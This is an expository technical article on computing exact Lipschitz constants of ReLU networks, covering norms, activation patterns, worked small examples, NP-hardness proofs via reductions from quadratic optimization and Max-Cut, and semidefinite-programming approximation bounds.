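# Exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks: NP-hardness and mixed-integer computation

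## What the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how much the function can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest number that the distance between two outputs, divided by the distance between their inputs, never exceeds for any two different inputs. If the constant is 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A neural network is a function from one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, to another, so its Lipschitz constant measures its worst-case sensitivity to changes in its input.

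The Lipschitz constant has several uses. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, and its margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that if the margin is m and the constant is L, with inputs and scores both measured in Euclidean distance, then no change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the prediction. With a margin of 1 and a constant of 1.414, the prediction is safe within a radius of 0.5. If we know only that the constant is at most 3, we can guarantee a radius of about 0.24. The constant also matters when a network controls a physical process, since a small sensor error should not change the commands much. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) computes an upper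 bound on the constant of a network that runs heating and cooling in homes. In learning theory, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on fresh data has an upper bound proportional to the constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, also mention certifying that a model treats similar individuals similarly, and training the Wasserstein GAN, a generative model in which one of the two networks must have a bounded constant.

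### Norms, duals and gradients

"Distance" needs a norm, which is a rule for the size of a list of numbers. For a function f with a single output, a chosen input norm ‖·‖ and a set X of inputs, the constant is

L(f, X) = the supremum of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all x ≠ y in X.

If X contains every input, this is the global Lipschitz constant. If X is a smaller region, such as a ball around one photograph, it is the local constant over that region. The local constant never exceeds the global one and is often much smaller, which is why *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a paper on fast estimates for deep networks, uses information about the region instead of estimating the global constant. For a network with several outputs, one must also choose a norm for the output, while for a single output the absolute value is enough.

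Three input norms are common. Each has a dual norm, which is used to measure gradients.

| Input norm | Size of an input change | Dual norm | Size of a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | l-infinity | largest absolute entry |
| l2 | Euclidean length | l2 | Euclidean length |
| l-infinity | largest absolute change | l1 | sum of the absolute entries |

The pairing is easiest to see on an affine function f(x) = a·x + b, whose gradient is a everywhere. A step h changes the output by a·h, so the constant is the largest value of a·h over steps of size at most 1, which is the definition of the dual norm of a. Under l1, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most 1, so the best step changes only a coordinate where a has its largest absolute value, and the constant equals that value. Under l-infinity, every coordinate can change by 1 at once, so the constant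 is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. Under l2, the best step points along a, and the constant is the l2 norm of a. A constant is named after its input norm, so "the l1 constant" measures input changes in l1 and is computed from gradients measured in l-infinity.

For a smooth function, the same reasoning applies at each point, and the constant is the supremum of the dual norm of the gradient over X. Luo and colleagues require X to be convex, so that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Otherwise, the function's values at two points on either side of a hole in X could differ by more than this supremum times the distance between the points.

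### Activation patterns and linear regions

A ReLU network is a non-smooth function built from layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, it computes R(a·x + b), where x is the input vector, a the weights, b the bias, and R(t) the larger of t and 0. A layer of these neurons is called a hidden layer, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Papers often count the output as a layer too, so their "2-layer network" has one hidden layer.

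A neuron is active at an input if the quantity inside R is positive there. An active neuron passes its weighted sum through unchanged, and an inactive one contributes nothing. List the state of every neuron as a 1 or a 0 and the result is the activation pattern of that input. All the inputs that share one pattern form a linear region, and within it the network is just an affine function, because every R has turned into either the identity or zero. With one hidden layer, and output weights c₁, …, cₙ on neurons whose input weights are a₁, …, aₙ, the gradient under the pattern s₁, …, sₙ is

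s₁c₁a₁ + s₂c₂a₂ + … + sₙcₙaₙ.

The boundaries between regions are then the flat surfaces aᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, which are lines for two inputs and planes for three. In deeper networks the boundaries bend, and the gradient is still constant on each region but becomes a product of weight matrices with some rows set to zero.

A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so it has finitely many gradients, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm among them, M. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) call this well known and give an elementary proof in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They first show that the constant is at least M. From a point strictly inside a region with gradient a, a short enough step in any direction stays inside the region, where the network is affine. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore that of the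 affine function, and in the best direction it equals the dual norm of a. This holds for every region, so the constant is at least M. They then show that it is at most M. The line segment between any two inputs x and y crosses finitely many regions. On each piece of the segment, the output changes by at most M times the length of the piece, and the lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the total change is at most M‖x − y‖.

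Only regions with an interior count here. An activation pattern that occurs only on a boundary must be handled separately, because the network may have no gradient there. The argument reduces a question about infinitely many pairs of inputs to a search through a finite list of regions, but that list grows very fast with the size of the network.

### A network with three neurons

A small network shows all of this at work. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and no biases:

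f(x1, x2) = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1).

The neurons switch between active and inactive on the lines x1 + x2 = 0, x1 − x2 = 0 and x1 = 0. These lines cut the plane into six sectors, listed below counterclockwise from the right.

| Sector | Pattern | Gradient | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 and x1 > −x2 | 1,1,1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 > x1 > 0 | 1,0,1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
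| x1 < 0 and x2 > −x1 | 1,0,0 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 < x2 and x1 < −x2 | 0,0,0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 < 0 and x2 < x1 | 0,1,0 | (1, −1) | 1.414 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 > 0 and x2 < −x1 | 0,1,1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The l2 constant is the largest entry in the l2 column, √2 or about 1.414. The network attains it between the inputs (−2, 3) and (−1, 4), which are √2 apart and have outputs 1 and 3. The l1 constant is 1, the largest entry in the l-infinity column, and the l-infinity constant is 2, the largest entry in the l1 column. Local constants can be smaller. Over the disk of radius 1 around (5, 0), which lies inside the first sector, the l2 constant is 1.

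Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but the list has only six because no input produces 1,1,0 or 0,0,1. If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, then their sum, 2·x1, is also positive, so the third neuron must be active. Similarly, if neither is positive, the third neuron must be off. A pattern is reachable if some input produces it, so these two are unreachable.

Checking whether a pattern is reachable means solving a system of linear inequalities, whereas the gradient formula can be applied to any list of 0s and 1s. Call the maximum gradient norm over all patterns, reachable or not, the relaxed constant. It is never smaller than the true constant, because the reachable patterns are among those it covers, but it can be larger. In our example, the eight patterns include the unreachable 1,1,0, whose gradient (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) has l2 norm 2, so the relaxed constant is too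 large by a factor of √2. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use a version of this relaxation in which each neuron's slope may take any value between 0 and 1. For ReLU networks this gives the same constant, because the norm is a convex function of each slope when the others are fixed, so its maximum is at 0 or 1. They also point out that the relaxed problem is itself hard, since the list of patterns is even longer than before.

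A much faster way to get an upper bound on the l2 constant of the whole network is to multiply the spectral norms (largest singular values) of its weight matrices, which standard software finds quickly. The bound holds because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, the ReLU step has constant 1, and the l2 constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. In the example, the first layer has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) and spectral norm √3, and the output weights (1, 1, −1) also have length √3. The product is 3, more than twice the true value.

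The product of the norms is larger than the Lipschitz constant because it treats the worst case of each layer as if they all happened together. The first layer stretches an input most when the input points along (1, 0), and the hidden neurons then receive (1, 1, 1). But the output layer responds most strongly to signals along (1, 1, −1). On (1, 1, 1) its third term cancels one of the others, and the output is only 1. Scaman and Virmaux estimate the size of this effect in an idealized setting, where each weight matrix has one dominant singular value and the corresponding directions in successive layers are random and independent. The product is then too large by a factor of at least about π for every hidden layer, or roughly 100 for a network with four hidden layers. They note that real weight matrices don't meet these assumptions, so the figure is only a rough indication. Luo and colleagues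 describe the product bound in general as quick to compute but typically loose.

The table gives all the constants for the example. For l1 and l-infinity, the last column uses the matching matrix norms, with the hidden layer measured in the same norm as the input.

| Input norm | True constant | Relaxed constant | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l2 | 1.414 | 2 | 3 |
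| l-infinity | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The relaxed constant happens to be exact for the l-infinity norm. The pattern 1,1,0 is still unreachable, but its gradient (2, 0) has the same l1 norm as (1, 1), a gradient the network attains.

The example is awkward because of the minus sign in front of R(x1). If it were a plus, the reachable pattern 1,1,1 would have the gradient (3, 0), and the true l2 constant, the relaxed one and the product of the layer norms would all be 3. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the true and relaxed l2 constants are equal for every network with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights all equal to 1. Since R(a·x) is the larger of 0·(a·x) and 1·(a·x), each neuron is always in the state that makes the output larger. Take the pattern whose gradient z is longest and move one unit from the origin in the direction of z.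 The output there is at least ‖z‖, the value that pattern would give, and the output at the origin is 0. The network therefore reaches the ratio ‖z‖ even if the pattern itself is unreachable. The result also holds for other positive output weights, because one can move them inside R. The argument fails for negative output weights, because a neuron with a negative weight is in the state that makes the output smaller.

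### Bounds, exact values and hardness

An estimator is any method that returns a value in place of the exact constant. How that value can be used depends on whether it is an upper or a lower bound. A lower bound is easy to get from the ratio for any single pair of inputs, or from the gradient norm at any point where the network has a gradient. It shows that the network is at least that sensitive. An upper bound is harder to get because it must hold for all inputs at once, but Scaman and Virmaux consider it more valuable because guarantees require it. In the robustness formula above, using 3 instead of 1.414 gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. Using a lower bound of 1 gives a radius of 0.71, which is unjustified. Some estimates are not guaranteed to be either kind of bound. For example, the heating study has no formula for the building itself, so it uses the largest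 ratio found in recorded data between pairs of moments with nearly equal conditions. For its network, the study uses an upper bound computed with LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming that gives a tighter bound than the product of the layer norms.

The exact Lipschitz constant is both an upper and a lower bound. Jordan and Dimakis argue that it is worth computing even if the method works only on small networks, because without it nobody can tell how far off the estimators are.

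To study how hard the exact value is to compute, Scaman and Virmaux pose a yes-or-no question, as is usual in complexity theory: given the weights of a network with one hidden layer and a number ℓ, is the l2 constant at most ℓ? They prove that this problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems (the P ≠ NP conjecture), although nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some methods may still be quick on many of the networks people use.

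A reduction can show that computing Lipschitz constants is hard by quickly turning each instance of a problem already known to be hard into a network whose constant gives the answer. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) starts from MAX-2SAT. An instance of MAX-2SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "this or that", and the task is to satisfy as many of them as possible. The reduction produces a ReLU network with a single input and more than one hidden layer. The input range splits into short intervals, one for each setting of the variables, and on each interval the steepest slope is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of conditions that the setting satisfies. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of conditions that can be satisfied together, so dividing the constant by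 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives that number.

An algorithm approximates the constant L within a factor k if its answer always lies between L/k and kL. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana write the factor as 1 + ε and ask how the running time depends on ε. Often the algorithm may only overestimate, and then its answer lies between L and kL. In the three-neuron network, the relaxed l2 constant is off by a factor of 1.41 and the product bound by a factor of 2.12, but an approximation factor has to hold for every network. For MAX-2SAT, it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor below 22/21. The Lipschitz constant in the reduction is a fixed multiple of the MAX-2SAT optimum, so the same limit applies to Lipschitz constants. This rules out fast algorithms that are always accurate to within a little under 5 percent, but not ones that are always accurate to within a factor of two.

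## The first NP-hardness proof, for one hidden layer and the Euclidean norm

Scaman and Virmaux define LIP-CST as the problem of deciding whether a network's l2 Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ. An instance consists of ℓ and two weight matrices, M₁ for the hidden layer and M₂ for the output. The network has no biases and computes f(x) = M₂R(M₁x), where R applies the ReLU to each entry. Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that LIP-CST is NP-hard, even though a network with one hidden layer and no biases is about the simplest ReLU network. Two years later this was still the only hardness result that Jordan and Dimakis could cite, and it covered only exact computation of the l2 constant over all inputs.

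### Choosing which neurons are active

The proof starts from a problem in quadratic optimization. We have vectors h₁, …, hₚ with n entries each, and we look for numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 that make

(h₁·σ)² + (h₂·σ)² + … + (hₚ·σ)²

as large as possible. With H = h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₚhₚᵀ, the same sum is σᵀHσ. The possible choices of σ fill an n-dimensional hypercube. The sum is a convex function of σ, so its minimum is easy to find (here it is 0, at σ = 0). Its maximum is always at a corner of the cube, where every σᵢ is 0 or 1, but there are 2ⁿ corners and no obvious way to tell which is best. In *Computational complexity of norm-maximization*, Bodlaender, Gritzmann, Klee and colleagues (1990) proved that this search over corners is NP-hard even when H is positive definite, meaning that σᵀHσ is positive for every σ except 0.

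To turn this into a network, Scaman and Virmaux use the vectors h₁, …, hₚ as the columns of M₁. The network then has p inputs and n neurons, and the weights of neuron i are the i-th entries of all the h's. They make M₂ a row of ones, so the output is the sum of the neurons' outputs. Each corner s of the cube corresponds to a choice of which neurons are active. The gradient under the pattern s is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and its entries are h₁·s, …, hₚ·s. Its squared length is therefore the quadratic function above, evaluated at s.

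The neurons' weights also show why the problem is difficult. The entry of H in row i and column j is the dot product aᵢ·aⱼ of the weight vectors of neurons i and j. So the squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of the active weight vectors, plus 2aᵢ·aⱼ for every pair of active neurons. This last term is positive when the two weight vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions, so whether activating a neuron lengthens the gradient depends on which others are active.

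So far we have only the relaxed constant, and we still need to show that it equals the true one. Since H is positive definite, it has full rank, so the n weight vectors are linearly independent and M₁x can be any vector in ℝⁿ. To reach a given activation pattern, we choose a positive entry for each neuron that should be active and a negative entry for each that should not, then solve for x. Every pattern is therefore reachable, so the two constants are equal. The proof doesn't need full rank, because all the output weights are 1, and the two constants agree for such networks by the argument of Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana in the previous section.

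The published appendix gives the spectral norm of the one-row matrix M₂diag(σ)M₁ as the sum of the squares (hᵢ·σ)², but the norm is the square root of that sum. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the next line correctly maximizes the squared norm, and the same σ maximizes the norm and its square.

The hard problem asks whether some σ gives a large value, while LIP-CST asks whether the constant is small. A "no" to "is L at most ℓ?" is a "yes" to "does some pattern have a gradient longer than ℓ?", so anyone with a fast method for LIP-CST could solve the hard problem by flipping the answer. LIP-CST is therefore NP-hard in the sense defined earlier. Under a stricter convention, in which a reduction must turn yes-instances into yes-instances, the same proof makes it coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana avoid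 the issue by asking whether the constant is at least a given threshold. For positive output weights, they show that this version is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because a single pattern with a long enough gradient is a short proof of "yes". Nobody knows a comparably short proof that L ≤ ℓ, which is a claim about all the patterns.

### A network built from Max-Cut

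The proof is short, but it relies on a hard problem about quadratic functions that is unfamiliar to most readers. Starting from a problem about graphs makes the source of the difficulty easier to see. The network below is this report's own example, not Scaman and Virmaux's, so each step includes a check.

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The edges between the groups are called the cut. Max-Cut is NP-hard, and *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) introduces it as perhaps the simplest nontrivial constraint satisfaction problem.

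Take a graph with n vertices and m edges and build a network as follows.

- Each vertex becomes a neuron, and the output is the sum of all the neurons.
- Each edge becomes an input. It has weight +1 at the neuron for one end of the edge, −1 at the neuron for the other end, and 0 everywhere else. It does not matter which end gets the +1.
- Each neuron also has a private input, with a small weight d, that no other neuron receives.

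The network has n neurons and n + m inputs, and takes polynomial time to construct. Each activation pattern splits the vertices into active and inactive ones.

First, the gradient. The entry for an edge input is the sum of its weights at the active neurons. If both ends are active, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If neither end is active, it is also 0. If exactly one end is active, it is +1 or −1. The entry for a private input is d if its neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Squaring and adding gives

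squared gradient norm = (number of cut edges) + d² × (number of active neurons).

Second, every activation pattern is reachable. If all the edge inputs are 0, and each private input is 1 when its neuron should be active and −1 when it should not, then every neuron receives d or −d, as required. The private inputs are there for this purpose, and they make the weight matrix full rank, as in the 2018 proof. Without them, each edge input would add to one neuron what it takes from another, so the sums that the neurons receive would always total 0 and could never all be positive.

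Third, we need to recover the size of the best cut from L. We choose d so that nd² < 1; d = 1/n works for any graph with at least two vertices. If C is the number of edges in the best cut, then C ≤ L² < C + 1. A program that computed L exactly could find C by squaring L and rounding down.

A solver for LIP-CST returns only yes or no, so we must choose a suitable threshold ℓ. If the graph has a cut with at least k edges, L is at least √k. Otherwise, L is at most √(k − 1 + nd²). We can therefore give the solver any fraction ℓ that is at least √(k − 1 + nd²) and less than √k, and a "no" means that the cut exists. With d = 1/n, the gap between the two square roots is at least 1/(4√k), so it always contains a multiple of 1/(4k), and ℓ never needs many digits. (The natural threshold in Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's reduction is also an irrational square root, and they also round it to a nearby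 fraction.) Calling the solver once for each k from 1 to m finds the size of the best cut, so a fast method for LIP-CST would give a fast method for Max-Cut.

The choice of norm matters here. If we measured input changes in l1, the constant would be the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. That value is 1 for every graph with an edge, so it would not depend on the graph's cuts.

### The triangle

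The smallest interesting case is a triangle, with three vertices and three edges. Call the edge inputs x₁₂, x₁₃ and x₂₃ and the private inputs t₁, t₂ and t₃, and let d = 0.1. The network is

f = R(x₁₂ + x₁₃ + 0.1t₁) + R(−x₁₂ + x₂₃ + 0.1t₂) + R(−x₁₃ − x₂₃ + 0.1t₃).

Its eight patterns fall into four kinds.

| Active neurons | Number of patterns | Cut edges | Squared gradient norm | Gradient norm |
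|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 3 | 2 | 2.01 | 1.418 |
| two | 3 | 2 | 2.02 | 1.421 |
| three | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.173 |

No split of a triangle cuts all three edges, because two of the three vertices always end up in the same group. The best cut has two edges, and the Lipschitz constant is √2.02, or about 1.421. It approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 as d shrinks.

We can confirm the value with a pair of inputs. When only neurons 1 and 2 are active, the gradient has entries 0, 1 and 1 for x₁₂, x₁₃ and x₂₃, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for the private inputs. If we use this gradient as the input, the first two neurons each receive 1.01 and the third receives −2, so the output is 2.02. At the origin the output is 0, and the distance between the two inputs is √2.02. The ratio of the change in output to the distance is therefore √2.02, which matches the table.

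For the yes-or-no version, we can test whether the triangle has a cut with two edges by choosing an ℓ between √1.03 ≈ 1.015 and √2 ≈ 1.414, say 1.2. The constant exceeds 1.2, so the cut exists. For three edges, we choose an ℓ between √2.03 ≈ 1.425 and √3 ≈ 1.732, say 1.5. The constant is at most 1.5, so no such cut exists.

The product of the layer norms gives a much looser bound. The first layer has spectral norm √3.01 and the output weights (1, 1, 1) have length √3, so the product is about 3.005, more than twice the true constant. The output layer responds most strongly when it receives equal signals from all three neurons. But the edge inputs cannot raise all three neurons together, because whatever they add to one they subtract from another. Only the private inputs can, and their weight is 0.1. As the last row of the table shows, the network hardly responds when every neuron is active.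 It is sensitive only because the ReLU discards negative signals that would otherwise cancel the positive ones.

For every graph, the product bound is at least twice the true constant. We leave out the private inputs, which can be as weak as we like, and take the vector with 1 for each active neuron and −1 for each inactive one. Multiplying it by the transpose of M₁ gives ±2 for every cut edge and 0 for every other edge, so the squared length of the result is 4 times the number of cut edges, or 4C. The square of the product bound is n times the squared spectral norm of M₁, which is at least this squared length. The product bound is therefore at least 2√C, while the true constant is √C. For a square, with four vertices and four edges, the constant is 2 and the product is exactly 4.

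### A constant factor is already out of reach

Scaman and Virmaux's theorem covers only the exact constant, so it leaves open whether a fast method could get within, say, one percent. The Max-Cut network rules that out too, because Max-Cut is hard even to approximate closely. According to *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026), the best result in 1998 was that approximating the largest cut within a factor of 83/84 is NP-hard. Johan Håstad improved the factor to 16/17 in 2001, which is still the best result that does not depend on an additional conjecture. Equivalently, according to the survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, a fast algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 17/16 would imply P = NP. The same limit holds for an algorithm that only estimates the size of the largest cut without finding it.

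Suppose a fast algorithm always returned an upper bound on L that was too large by a factor of at most k. Its square would be an upper bound on L², which is the size of the best cut plus at most 1/n. Some cut always contains at least half of the edges, so on large graphs the extra 1/n is negligible, and the square would overestimate the best cut by a factor of at most about k². If k² were less than 17/16, this would contradict Håstad's result. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within a factor smaller than √(17/16), about 1.031, even for one hidden layer. If the algorithm may err by a factor of c in either direction, multiplying its answer by c gives an upper bound that is too large by a factor of at most c², so c cannot be less than the square root of 1.031, about 1.015.

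The number 1.031 is not new. Shenmaier (2017), in *The Longest Vector Sum Problem*, studied how to choose the subset of a list of vectors whose sum is longest. If the vectors are the weight vectors of a one-hidden-layer network whose output weights are all 1, the l2 constant is the length of this longest sum. Shenmaier proved, also by a reduction from Max-Cut, that approximating this length within a factor better than √(16/17) is hard. His reduction may well resemble the network above. He adds that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, 16/17 can be replaced by about 0.879, which would raise our limit to about 1.067. That conjecture, which is unproved, concerns how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

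For networks with positive output weights, the approximation limit is √(π/2), about 1.253, which is higher than 1.067. A polynomial-time algorithm achieves this factor, and none can do better unless P = NP. The guarantee does not extend to networks with negative output weights, where the true constant can be smaller than the relaxed one.

### Trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a family of specially constructed hard networks is enough to prove it. The weights of the Max-Cut network encode a graph, a structure that ordinary training is not designed to produce. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the Lipschitz constants of trained networks are easy or hard to compute.

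Some members of the family are easy too. If a graph's vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, as in the square, a simple walk along the edges finds the groups. The best cut then contains all m edges, and the constant is about √m. Small networks are also easy. One hidden layer of 20 neurons has about a million patterns, which a laptop can check one by one. Scaman and Virmaux search all the patterns of a layer this size in SeqLip, one of their methods for computing upper bounds.

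The reduction may also be unrepresentative because it uses n + m inputs, so the input dimension grows with the graph. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana point out that if the dimension stays fixed, listing the linear regions of a one-hidden-layer network takes polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the dimension. Scaman and Virmaux train networks on data with two inputs and find a value close to the true constant by computing gradients on a grid of points. They have no such reference value for image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs or more. They obtain an upper bound in the millions for AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, and leave open whether it is near the true constant. The hardness theorem doesn't help answer this, because it concerns the time needed to compute the constant, not how close any particular bound is to it.

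A local constant is easy to compute when the ball lies inside a single linear region, but restricting the inputs to a ball does not make the problem easier in general. In networks without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In the triangle network, we can shrink the input that we compared with the origin by a factor of a thousand and the ratio is still √2.02. For such networks, the local constant over any ball around the origin, however small, therefore equals the global one and is just as hard to compute.

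## Which norms are hard for one hidden layer

The l2 constant of the Max-Cut network grows with the size of the graph's maximum cut, but its l1 constant is 1 for every graph with an edge. The difficulty of computing a Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the norm we use to measure changes in the input. With one hidden layer, we have to find the activation pattern with the largest gradient norm and check that some input produces it. Every pattern is reachable in the Max-Cut network, so we only have to search for the largest gradient, which makes networks of this kind the easiest ones for comparing norms.

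### Three norms when every pattern is reachable

An active neuron with input weights aᵢ and output weight cᵢ adds the vector wᵢ = cᵢaᵢ to the gradient. If every activation pattern is reachable, the gradient can equal the sum of any subset of w₁, …, wₙ, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm among these sums.

For the l1 constant, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, so we can work on one input coordinate at a time. To make entry j of the gradient as large as possible, we activate exactly the neurons whose wᵢ has a positive j-th entry. To make it as negative as possible, we activate those with a negative one. This gives a closed form:

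l1 constant = the largest, over all inputs j, of the sum of the positive entries wᵢⱼ and the absolute sum of the negative ones.

The calculation takes one pass through the weights. In the three-neuron network R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1), the vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The positive entries add up to 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, and the negative entries add up to −1 for each, so the formula gives a relaxed constant of 2. The true constant is 1.

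For the l2 constant, we can't treat the coordinates separately, because the same selection of neurons determines every entry of the gradient. We have to maximize a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, as in the proof by Scaman and Virmaux.

For the l-infinity constant, we need the largest sum of absolute entries. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative, so we can write the constant as the largest value of

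the sum of sᵢ tⱼ wᵢⱼ over all neurons i and inputs j,

where sᵢ is 0 or 1 for each neuron and tⱼ is +1 or −1 for each input. If we know the signs, the best neurons are easy to find: we activate neuron i exactly when t·wᵢ is positive. If we know the neurons, the best signs are easy too. The difficulty is in choosing both together.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, connect this problem to the cut norm of a matrix. To find the cut norm, we select some rows and some columns, add up the entries where they cross, and look for the selection that makes the absolute value of the sum as large as possible. Given a matrix, we can build a network with a neuron for each column and an input for each row, using the matrix entries as the weights. All output weights are 1. We then add one more input, whose weight at each neuron is the sum of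 that neuron's other weights. Suppose that, under some pattern, the positive gradient entries for the original inputs add up to P and the negative ones to −N. The entry for the extra input is P − N, so the l1 norm of the gradient is P + N + |P − N|, which is twice the larger of P and N. The l-infinity constant is therefore exactly twice the cut norm. (The paper defines the cut norm without the absolute value, but the identity needs it, as a matrix with only negative entries shows.)

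Noga Alon and Assaf Naor proved in 2004 that the cut norm is MAXSNP-hard, so for some constant factor above 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within that factor unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues state the corresponding result for the relaxed constant, but it also holds for the true constant because the output weights in their network are all 1.

### The Max-Cut network in each norm

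The l1 norm of the Max-Cut network's gradient is the number of cut edges plus d times the number of active neurons. The squared l2 norm has the same formula with d² in place of d. For the triangle with d = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is 1 in the l1 norm, 1.421 in the l2 norm and 2.2 in the l-infinity norm.

Hardness is simplest to prove for the l-infinity norm. With d = 1/n, the constant is at least C, the number of edges in a maximum cut, and less than C + 1. For a whole number k, the constant is therefore at least k exactly when the graph has a cut with at least k edges, so the thresholds involve no square roots. Håstad's limit also applies directly, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound on the l-infinity constant within a factor smaller than 17/16, or about 1.063. The same network gave a factor of only 1.031 for l2.

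The norms differ because an l-infinity change of size 1 can use every edge input at once, while combining several edges does not increase the effect of an l1 change. With the l-infinity change, the output changes by the number of cut edges, provided that one selection of active neurons works for all of them.

The Lipschitz constant for the easy norm gives rough bounds on the constants for the hard ones. The Euclidean length of a vector with d entries is between its largest absolute entry and √d times that entry, and the sum of its absolute entries is at most d times the largest one. The Lipschitz constants satisfy the same inequalities, so when the closed form is exact, it determines the l2 constant within a factor of √d and the l-infinity constant within a factor of d. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, these factors are 28 and 784. Wang and colleagues consider bounds converted from one norm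 to another too loose to be useful in practice.

### Approximations with a guaranteed factor

For l2 and l-infinity, fast algorithms can approximate the relaxed constant to within a fixed factor. They use semidefinite programming, a type of optimization over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

For l2, we maximize the sum over all pairs of neurons of sᵢsⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), where each sᵢ is 0 or 1. Substituting sᵢ = (1 + tᵢ)/2 replaces these choices with signs tᵢ = ±1. We multiply the terms that contain only a single tᵢ by an extra sign t₀, so the objective becomes a sum of products tᵢtⱼ with known coefficients. We then replace each sign tᵢ with a unit vector uᵢ in a high-dimensional space, and each product tᵢtⱼ with the dot product uᵢ·uⱼ. Signs correspond to the special case where all the unit vectors lie on a single line, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the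 original one. A semidefinite program can compute it.

Yurii Nesterov showed in 1998 that this upper bound is at most π/2 times the true maximum. The proof turns the vectors back into signs by choosing a random plane through the origin and giving each vector +1 or −1 according to the side it is on. On average, the product of the signs given to uᵢ and uⱼ is (2/π)·arcsin(uᵢ·uⱼ). The coefficient matrix here is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, so the average objective is at least 2/π times the upper bound. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average. Because the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the maximum, its upper bound is too large by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.253. Wang and colleagues apply this result to networks and show that for one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron, a variant of the LipSDP method, solves the dual of the same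 program and so returns the same value.

The l-infinity problem contains products sᵢtⱼ of two different kinds of variables, and its coefficients are the weights themselves, so Nesterov's result doesn't apply. Alon and Naor instead used an inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956. By this inequality, replacing signs with unit vectors in such a sum multiplies the maximum by at most a constant K, whatever the matrix. The exact value of K is unknown, but it is below 1.783. Wang and colleagues extend the method from signs to the 0-or-1 choices of a network and obtain the same factor.

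These factors probably can't be improved much. Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket proved that achieving a factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard when the choices are signs, and Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved the corresponding result for K, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. Both results apply to networks because R(a·x) + R(−a·x) = |a·x|, so a pair of such neurons adds either a or −a to the gradient, which is a choice of sign.

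Wang and colleagues report that the relaxed constant has a constant-factor approximation for input norms lp with p at least 2, but that for p below 2 it is hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost as fast as a power of the problem size. The hardness claim needs an exception for p = 1, where the closed form gives the relaxed constant exactly.

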